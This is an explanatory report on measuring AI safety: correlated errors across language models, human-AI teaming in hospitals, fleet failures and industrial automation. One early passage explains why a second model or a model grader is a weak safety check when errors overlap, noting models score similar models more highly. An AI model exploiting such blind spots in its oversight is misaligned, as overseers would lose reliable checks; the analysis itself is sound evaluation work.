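Using several different programs, or having one check another, could reduce failures caused by identical software. How much this helps depends on whether the programs fail on different cases.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification, a simplified missile-defense problem in which the program must decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test cases. Each program failed on about 700 cases on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. The students had found the same parts of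 the problem hard, such as the geometry of points lying almost on a line.

Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three of these programs would be wrong on about 37 cases in a million, a 19-fold improvement over a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would be wrong on about one in a million, a 640-fold improvement. Using different programs was well worth doing, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the number of failures by a factor of more than 30.

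Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched 33% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between large, accurate models from different companies.

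Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Counting agreement alone is misleading, because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the questions. The researchers instead measured how much the models' answers overlapped beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They found that models' mistakes overlapped more as the models became more capable.

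Later in 2025, *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, tested models on open-ended requests. When 25 models each produced 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the answers were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. This measures similar ideas rather than shared errors, but it suggests models also resemble each other outside multiple-choice tests.

Some of the shared errors may come from the tests rather than the models. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6% of the questions in one widely used test were faulty, for example because the answer key was wrong. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are scored as sharing a mistake. This affects the most accurate models most, because they make few real errors, so it could explain part of the trend with capability. The three studies also tested models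 that companies have since replaced. An evaluator should measure the overlap again on the models and tasks being evaluated.

The overlap makes a second model less effective as a safety check. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model, which also gets 10% wrong, answers the same questions, and a person investigates every disagreement. If the errors are independent, the second model will get about 10 of those 100 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on about 3, so the check catches about 97 errors. Now suppose the second model gets 50 of the 100 wrong, because the same questions are hard for both, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The check still catches 70 errors, but it misses 30, about nine times as many as if the errors were independent.

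Asking one model to grade another has a related weakness. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own. A check that uses different information is more likely to fail on different cases. For example, radar can detect an obstacle that a camera misses in glare, whereas a second program analyzing the same camera image may miss it too. Human reviewers can also miss the same things as an AI, so how often this happens needs to be measured.

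### What an evaluator should do

The work can begin with a list of everything that several units share, including services that belong to other companies. For each item, the evaluator should find out what the units do if it disappears, slows down or gives wrong answers. For a driverless fleet, part of the list might look like this:

| Shared dependency | A test that involves many cars |
|---|---|
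| Driving software | Run a new release on every recorded meeting with a school bus or road closure |
| Remote staff | Have all the cars in a district request help within ten minutes |
| Mobile network and cloud servers | Cut the connection to a group of moving cars on a closed track |
| Charging | Simulate a traffic jam that doubles the length of every trip |
| Emergency hotline | Have dispatchers make 30 calls in an hour and time the answers |

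Testing cars one at a time would probably have missed the problem in San Francisco, because a single car at a dark traffic light would have received its answer promptly. Tests should also combine failures, since an earthquake could cut power, damage the mobile network and block roads within a minute, while emergency services need the streets clear. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in Aaj News' *Waymo’s outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA asks companies for emergency plans, updated as their fleets grow, and for joint exercises with the city.

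Identifying failures that happened together requires logging the start time, duration, place and software version of every stoppage, and counting the number of events and the number of cars in each. An analyst can then look for clusters. If a fleet averages one stalled car every ten minutes and the stalls are independent, ten or more in the same ten minutes should happen by chance less than once in a century. The expected number has to allow for rush hours and bad weather, but a cluster that large deserves investigation even if nobody was hurt. California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot continue without help. However, Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential, and SFMTA has asked the regulator to make such data public.

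Companies should also stagger updates. This would have limited the CrowdStrike outage, because the computers crashed almost immediately. It works less well for faults that rarely appear. Waymo's school-bus fault led to 12 citations in about 14 million miles, assuming the fleet kept driving two million miles a week. At that rate, a trial group of 5% of the cars would have taken about 12 weeks to get one citation, although the company's own monitoring could have found the fault sooner. Staggering also delays repairs, and Waymo took 12 days to spread its urgent school-bus fix through the fleet. An evaluator should ask how many miles the trial group drives before the rest of the fleet gets an update, and which faults are too rare to appear in that distance.

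## Testing people and AI together: hospitals

Hospitals mostly use AI for advice and leave the decision to a doctor or nurse, so the AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine the accident rate. The clinician may catch what the AI misses, but may also work differently because the AI is there.

### How the misses combine

Suppose a clinician catches 80% of hazards, such as dangerous drug doses, and an AI catches 60%. If the clinician acts whenever either of them notices a hazard, only the hazards that both miss get through:

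$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{clinician misses}) \times P(\text{AI misses, given that the clinician misses})$$

If a clinician misses 20% of hazards, an AI misses 40%, and their misses are independent, then 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4) get past both. Adding the AI would therefore prevent 60% of the clinician's misses, even though the AI alone is worse than the clinician at catching hazards.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this calculation to criticize a laboratory-safety test whose designers called AI models unsafe because none recognized more than 70% of hazards. The criticism is fair, but the calculation depends on two assumptions that often fail. It assumes that the clinician stays as careful with the AI as without it, and that the clinician and the AI don't tend to find the same cases hard.

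| | Clinician misses | AI misses, out of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 20% | | 20% |
| Independent misses | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Clinician relaxes | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Same cases are hard for both | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Clinician relaxes and same cases are hard | 50% | 70% | 35% |

The AI still catches 60% of all hazards in every row that includes it. Overlap between the AI's misses and the clinician's reduces the benefit but can't make the pair worse than the clinician alone, because even if the AI missed everything the clinician missed, the share of hazards missed would stay at 20%. The pair can do worse than the clinician alone if the clinician relaxes. With independent misses, the clinician's own detection rate can fall from 80% to 50% before the gain disappears. When the AI misses 70% of what the clinician misses, the gain disappears once the clinician's rate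 falls to 71%.

The reason a person catches fewer hazards also matters. Radpour gives the example of a tired researcher on a night shift who catches only 50% of hazards, working with an AI that catches 70%. Together they miss 15%, far fewer than the 50% the researcher would miss alone. But if the researcher catches only 50% because the AI is there, the 15% should be compared with the 20% that an attentive person would have missed, and the improvement is small.

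Acting on every warning also produces more false alarms. If the clinician wrongly suspects a problem in 5% of healthy patients and the AI in 10%, the pair will do so in up to 15%. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor problem, but in a hospital they can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or course of antibiotics.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation complacency makes people check less, but bad advice can also mislead people who are paying attention. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment on this at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. A good rating was high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others.

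Participants worked with no AI, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, AI notes highlighting the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own. When participants saw a misleading prediction, they got those cases wrong too, instead of correcting the algorithm's mistakes. The notes didn't help much, even when the data they highlighted contradicted the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown on screen as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away", according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

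Morey and colleagues don't think the participants were making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI, so the experiment is better evidence that AI advice changes people's judgment than that it makes them stop checking. It doesn't show how often this would happen on a ward, because the researchers chose cases that included AI failures, and most participants were undergraduates.

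An average would hide the problem. If good advice makes nurses 60% better, bad advice makes them 108% worse (the midpoints of the two ranges), and 5% of the advice is bad, the nurses would do about 52% better on average. A hospital looking only at that figure would not see the patients the AI put at risk.

Complacency could also weaken the AI. CONCERN is an early-warning system that was tested in a randomized hospital trial. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, the trial's first author, credits it with saving lives. But CONCERN estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on that patient. If nurses came to trust its estimates and checked less often, it would lose some of the information it needs.

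### Losing a skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Unlike complacency, which affects work done with the AI, it shows up when the AI is absent.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to point out adenomas. They looked at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

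Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The Hospitalist reported that the rate fell in every center, but by widely varying amounts.

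This is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the AI may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centers introduced AI. Busier doctors may have had less time for each examination. Comparing these centers with others that became equally busy without AI would help separate the effect of AI from that of the heavier workload.

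Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may have kept their ability but looked less carefully. The study's conclusion, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, refers to "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour". If the doctors were only less careful, a reminder might restore their performance in days, whereas a lost skill would require retraining.

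AI can still have a net benefit even if it causes deskilling. Suppose doctors used to find adenomas in 28% of patients, and now find them in 32% with AI and 22% without it. The average is higher than before as long as the AI works in more than 60% of examinations. But deskilling can also turn a single fault into a correlated failure, because if the software fails across a whole hospital, every doctor there drops to 22% on the same day.

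### Breast screening

MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden, provides the strongest evidence that AI can help doctors without making them miss more diagnoses. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. According to Nordic Life Science, earlier results showed that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, without more false alarms.

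Some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers does not prove that fewer women come to harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported this number for about 106,000 women.

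| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. AI-supported screening passed that test, but the trial does not prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

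These figures also show why detection and harm need separate counts. They imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only about 11 fewer. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after those two years or not at all. Finding a dangerous tumor several years early could save a life, but finding a harmless one only exposes a woman to treatment. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous and how many were harmless.

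A larger trial, Britain's EDITH, may settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. It is about to recruit patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix*. Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether software can replace the second radiologist for 700,000 women at 30 sites. If half of them get the AI and interval cancers are as common as in Sweden, a 12% reduction would mean about 74 fewer, just enough to distinguish from chance.

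Hospitals can also use AI to choose who gets a further test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers used software to identify women at high risk among those with clear mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". This large effect comes from the AI and the scan together. To isolate the AI's part, researchers would have to offer the same number of scans to women chosen in another way, such as by breast density.

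### Language models that advise clinicians

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a language model called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during visits. It gives a green, yellow or red signal, and a clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

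*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes Penda's first large study. Independent physicians reviewed the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

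*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of whether patients did better with the tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Experts who reviewed a sample of 2,000 visits again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

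After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages are misleading.

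The trial was too small to detect a change in rare, severe harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so a current version might do better.

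Clinicians often ignored good advice, so complacency does not explain the weak effect on patients. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28%.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), many of the same researchers reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when an earlier version of the system was in use. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician removed a risk that had been in the original notes. More risks were removed than added, but the benefit depends on how severe each one was, which these counts do not measure.

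The tool may also have taught clinicians something. During Penda's first study, the share of visits in which the initial signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI. Their skills may have improved, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But some may only have learned to fill in the form more completely, because leaving out vital signs, such as temperature, can trigger a red signal. Testing them without the tool would show what they had learned.

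*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why notes can improve more than care. Community health workers in Kano, Nigeria, wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading advice from a language model. A physician examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The physician also treated the patient, so the study measured errors in the plans, not harm to patients.

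The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice improved care in 95% of cases, but the physicians saw little difference. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points (the interval ran from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher). The share of plans lacking a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the workers also ordered more useless tests.

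Academic doctors who had only the written records for 59 of the patients judged that the AI's advice reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met those patients saw a fall of about 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known which patients would not keep up a more aggressive treatment. Either way, a study that relies only on written notes may overstate the benefit, because the AI improves the notes that the reviewers judge.

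The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. A hospital therefore can't assume that people will reject bad advice just because they are free to.

There is even less evidence on AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports on such systems and found that only two tested them with nurses in live work and none established a lasting benefit to patients.

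### Recalls and injury reports

Trials rarely last long enough to reveal unusual device failures, so investigators also look at recalls and injury reports. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters noted that AI-enabled devices authorized by the FDA have had about twice the baseline recall rate. This is a reason to examine the devices more closely, but it doesn't mean they injure twice as many patients. A recall may fix a fault before it hurts anyone, and the recall rate doesn't account for how often each device is used. AI devices are also newer on average, and if faults tend to surface soon after launch, newer devices will have more recalls whether or not they contain AI.

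The most prominent case involves TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to it. In the three years before that, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site. Between the change and November 2025, the FDA received at least 100 reports, and at least ten people were injured, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026).

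These numbers come from an investigation by the news agency Reuters, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It describes two patients who had strokes and sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any of the injuries. Acclarent also denies the allegations and says it only distributed the device, according to MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety*.

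The reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. But the FDA's database doesn't record how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Its use probably did grow somewhat, because the earlier period covers the device's first years on sale and the pandemic, when hospitals postponed many planned operations. Surgeons and lawyers may also have become more likely to report a problem once they knew that the device contained AI.

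The injury figures are weaker evidence than the total number of reports. If use had doubled and the risk per operation had stayed the same, there would have been about a 15% chance of at least ten of the eleven injuries falling in the later period. But doubled use could not explain the rise in total reports, so either use or reporting grew much more than that, or the device became less reliable. Integra could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the number of operations with and without the AI. Without those numbers, the reports can't show that the device is safe either.

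Few reports identify AI as the problem. According to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports on AI-enabled devices, and at least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software or algorithms. The rest may concern a broken cable or a surgeon's mistake, but they may also include AI errors that nobody recognized.

### A test procedure

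A hospital can learn much more from a planned test than from waiting for such reports. In *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), the Ohio State researchers say a test must, at a minimum, evaluate people and AI together and include both cases where the AI performs well and cases where it performs badly.

A hospital can first run the AI on past cases with known outcomes to find out how often the AI is wrong and on which cases. It then randomly assigns clinicians to judge those cases with or without the AI, and repeats the test with new cases after several months of ordinary use. The later test should again include clinicians working alone, because otherwise it cannot show whether using the AI has weakened their skills.

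The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Share of hazards the clinician catches | When the AI catches the hazard | When the AI misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, at the start | 80% | 80% |
| With AI, first week | 95% | 60% |
| With AI, after six months | 96% | 45% |
| Alone, after six months | 74% | 74% |

The hospital then weights the two columns by how often the AI catches hazards in practice. If it catches 90%, clinicians with AI catch 91.5% in the first week and 90.9% after six months, well above the original 80%. If it catches only 60%, they start at 81% and fall to 75.6%, which is below the original 80%, so the hospital would have been safer without the AI. The bottom row shows how much worse clinicians would perform if the software stopped working.

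An ordinary sample will contain too few AI mistakes to measure how often clinicians catch them. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, 200 cases will include only about ten mistakes. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% takes roughly 80 judgments of AI mistakes in each group, and more if the same few clinicians make many of them. The testers therefore have to add cases that the AI gets badly wrong, then correct for the added cases when they calculate the average. Misleading advice should appear only on past cases, where it cannot hurt a patient.

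A hospital that gets poor results may be able to keep the AI and change only when clinicians see its advice. In a Norwegian screening trial, radiologists first assess the images without the AI's results, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. They see those results only if they find something suspicious and discuss it with colleagues. A hospital that records these first readings can also track how well its clinicians perform without AI during normal work, although they may take less care if they know that an AI will check the same image.

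## Judging safety from thin records: industrial plants and power grids

A refinery may run for decades without an explosion, so counting explosions cannot show within a reasonable time whether AI has made them more or less likely. Regional blackouts raise the same problem. Investigators have to rely on planned tests and on more common events, such as worker injuries and small disturbances.

### What AI does in plants and grids

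Most AI in these industries gives warnings or forecasts. December 2025 guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate describes its uses layer by layer. Some of the small controllers that run a single machine or production line now contain a model that detects unusual readings. At the layers above, other models detect early signs of equipment failure and predict when machines across the site will need maintenance. Companies mostly use language models in their business offices, on data copied out of the plant.

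*Event recognition for improved safety management*, a case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes an AI camera system that monitors workers in factories, warehouses and ports and detects risks to them. Grid operators use AI to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. In some places AI adjusts the process itself. The guidance urges caution in those cases because a problem can grow before the operators notice it.

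A good AI warning system may not reduce accidents, because a company can use it to save money instead. A plant that overhauled a compressor every year might rely on the AI to warn of faults and switch to every two years. A grid operator with better forecasts might keep less spare capacity running. Both decisions can be sensible, but they may leave the accident rate unchanged even though the AI works well.

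### Why protective systems hide the AI's effect

Chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which are separate from the normal controls and usually have their own sensors and valves. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, the system closes a valve or cuts the heat, whatever the control software is doing. On a power grid, protective relays disconnect a short-circuited line within a fraction of a second. These systems typically follow fixed rules and don't use machine learning.

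Automatic shutdown systems stop most of an AI's mistakes from becoming accidents, which also keeps those mistakes out of the accident record. Suppose each of 100 plants has two dangerous pressure rises a year, and the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 times. The plants would have one accident every five years on average. If a badly tuned AI doubled the number of pressure rises, they would have two, too small a change to tell apart from bad luck. But emergency shutdowns would rise from about 200 to 400 a year, and an analyst would see that within months.

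Emergency shutdowns are therefore a much better measure than accidents, as long as the AI does not weaken the shutdown system. It could weaken the system if both relied on the same faulty sensor, or if managers tested the shutdown valves less often because an AI was monitoring the plant. If the shutdown system failed one time in 100 instead of one time in 1,000, accidents would become ten times as common even if the number of dangerous pressure rises stayed the same. An evaluator also has to check the shutdown system's test records.

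### Robots and injured workers

Much of the best accident evidence from factories concerns industrial robots. Most of the robots in these studies repeated programmed movements and did not learn, so the results show the effect of having machines take over dangerous work, not the effect of adding AI.

Economists rarely know which factories have robots, so they estimate each region's exposure to robots from its industries. If carmakers add five robots per 1,000 workers, and a fifth of a region's workers make cars, its exposure rises by one robot per 1,000 workers. Economists then compare injuries in regions where exposure rose a lot and regions where it rose little. A local boom could bring in robots and also cause injuries by making people work faster. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of a boom, Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, based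 their measure of American exposure on robot adoption in European industries.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2020) uses injury records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots (standard deviation measures how much places differ) was associated with 16% fewer injuries overall and 28% fewer in manufacturing. A later version puts the effect at about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect on the most severe injuries.

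Some of the harm may also not appear in injury records. In American counties, the same increase in exposure was associated with 7% more deaths from drugs and alcohol, which Gihleb and colleagues link to the pressure robots put on jobs. They found no significant effect on mental health in Germany, where new service jobs offset the factory jobs lost to robots.

The evidence on deaths at work is less consistent. Ang and colleagues found that 10% more robot exposure was associated with 0.9% fewer nonfatal injuries but 1.3% more deaths. They estimate that automation prevented about 33,000 injuries and added 42 deaths a year from 1996 to 2010. In monetary terms, they conclude that the deaths offset 14% to 27% of the benefit. The deaths would offset all of it only if one death counted as much as about 790 prevented injuries.

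The 42 deaths a year are hard to explain. Ang and colleagues cite a search of death records that found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. So most of the extra deaths would have to come from indirect effects, such as people moving into more dangerous jobs, or from something else that changed in the same states.

*The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic) found that a 10% increase in robots in European manufacturing was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths. A summary by the same researchers, *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* (International Federation of Robotics), reports that the injury rate fell by 3.2% and the death rate by 4.3% as robots spread. If both sets of figures used the same scale, the 3.2% drop in injuries would imply about 16% more robots, but the 4.3%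 drop in deaths would imply about 650% more. The size of the effect on deaths is therefore unclear.

According to the summary, the benefit was concentrated in high-technology industries and in countries where workers have a say in company decisions, such as Germany and Austria. There was no benefit in low-technology manufacturing, where most of the injuries and deaths happen.

The largest claimed effect comes from China, where workplace accidents fell by about 82% between 2013 and 2019. *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (VoxDev, 2025) credits robots with roughly 70% of the fall. The result held when cities with a lot of mining were excluded. That share is still surprisingly large given how much else about Chinese industry was changing, and a comparison of cities can't fully separate the effect of robots from that of newer factories or stricter inspections.

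### Warehouses

Warehouse robots seem to have reduced severe injuries, which make people miss work, but increased non-severe ones, which do not. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) covers 141 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries.

The change in total injuries depends on how common severe and non-severe injuries were to begin with. A warehouse that had four of each per 100 workers would end up with 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 8 to 9.5. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries were originally more than about half as common as severe ones. If the two were equally common, the warehouse has become safer only if a severe injury is at least 1.9 times as bad as a non-severe one.

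A faster pace of work is a plausible cause. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), non-severe injuries rose most during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale. Some workers at robotic sites wrote online that they had to pick items two to three times as fast as people at other sites.

Some of the change could also come from how employers handle injuries. A worker with a sprained wrist misses work unless the site has a desk job free. If robotic warehouses have more light work available, some injuries that would have been counted as severe are counted as non-severe instead. This could explain the whole result only if non-severe injuries were originally about half as common as severe ones. Otherwise, the fall in the number of severe injuries would not match the rise in the number of non-severe ones.

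The same definitions may explain much of a public dispute over injuries at Amazon's warehouses. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a union coalition that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at Amazon's other sites. The coalition counts injuries that put someone on light duty as serious, whereas Burtch and colleagues count them as non-severe. Amazon replies that its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries in 2022. Both sides compare sites that may also differ in size, age and the goods they handle, and both have an interest in the answer.

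### AI that watches for danger

There is much less evidence on AI meant to protect workers. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched for studies that measured whether such tools reduced injury or illness. Of 1,255 articles published since 2018, two qualified, and one of those was of low quality. The other provides no evidence about accidents, because it was a trial of a chatbot that sent exercises to office workers in Japan with stiff necks and sore backs. Over 12 weeks, the share with severe symptoms fell from 77% to 33% with the chatbot and from 76% to 67% without it.

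The search ended in early 2024, so it missed newer studies. Some companies are already using AI for health and safety without waiting for the evidence. In the Institute for Work & Health's *Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* (2025), a quarter of the safety professionals surveyed in two Canadian provinces said their organizations did so.

Vendors report more impressive numbers. Voxel, which sells camera monitoring, cites injury reductions of "up to 77%" in *38 Factory Safety Monitoring Trends* (2026). "Up to" means that this was the best result, and a warehouse with 13 injuries one year and 3 the next would show a fall of that size. Companies are also more likely to buy monitoring after a bad year, and injuries would probably have fallen the following year anyway.

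A large company could run a proper trial by installing the cameras at all its sites, turning on the alerts at a randomly chosen half, and comparing injuries. If there are five injuries per 100 workers a year, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 7,000 workers in each group for a year, and somewhat more because workers at the same site share conditions.

The website Synapse summarizes *Process safety in the era of AI* (Selvam D, Raja T and Mehar, 2026), a paper on preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks. According to the summary, AI "led to a significant decrease in incidents", including a 30% reduction in safety breaches. The summary does not define a breach, name any plants or give a baseline for the 30% figure.

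According to its abstract, the paper by Selvam D and colleagues reviews methods for detecting leaks early, ranking alarms, analyzing incident reports and monitoring hazardous areas with cameras. It also proposes indicators for measuring the change in risk and a way to introduce AI in stages. The abstract reports no count of breaches and no comparison group, so the 30% should not be used as evidence that AI reduced accidents.

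Figures about human error can also lead readers to overestimate how many accidents AI could prevent. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that human error contributes directly or indirectly to 70% to 90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. AI could not prevent all of those accidents just by catching errors, because an error is usually one of several causes. Operators also prevent accidents that never appear in the statistics.

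### Language models in hazard analysis

Engineers also use AI to look for hazards before a plant starts running. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the design piece by piece and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe were too high, too low, or reversed. This takes weeks, and some vendors claim that AI can cut the effort of safety certification by 60% to 80%.

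*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several tests of language models on hazard analysis. In one, four leading models wrote HAZOP scenarios, and only 19% to 37% were valid. In another, 64% of a model's answers about hazards contained useful information. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 listed. Newer models would probably do better.

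These figures measure how much of the output is right, not how many of the real hazards it includes. A list of 100 scenarios with only 30 valid ones could still be worth reading if it contained the one hazard the engineers had missed. Relying on a list with 95 valid scenarios could be dangerous if the engineers then stopped looking for other hazards.

Siddique argues that this second risk is more serious. An engineer who starts from an AI's draft tends to think in its categories, spends time checking its entries instead of looking for new ones, and doubts any hazard the AI left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique's model multiplies these four effects together.

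Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and the AI finds 50%, and that they miss hazards independently.

| How they work | Engineer finds | Together they find |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 70% | 70% |
| Both work separately, then combine their lists | 70% | 85% |
| Engineer starts from the AI's draft, and each effect costs 10% | 46% | 73% |
| Engineer starts from the AI's draft, and each effect costs 20% | 29% | 64% |

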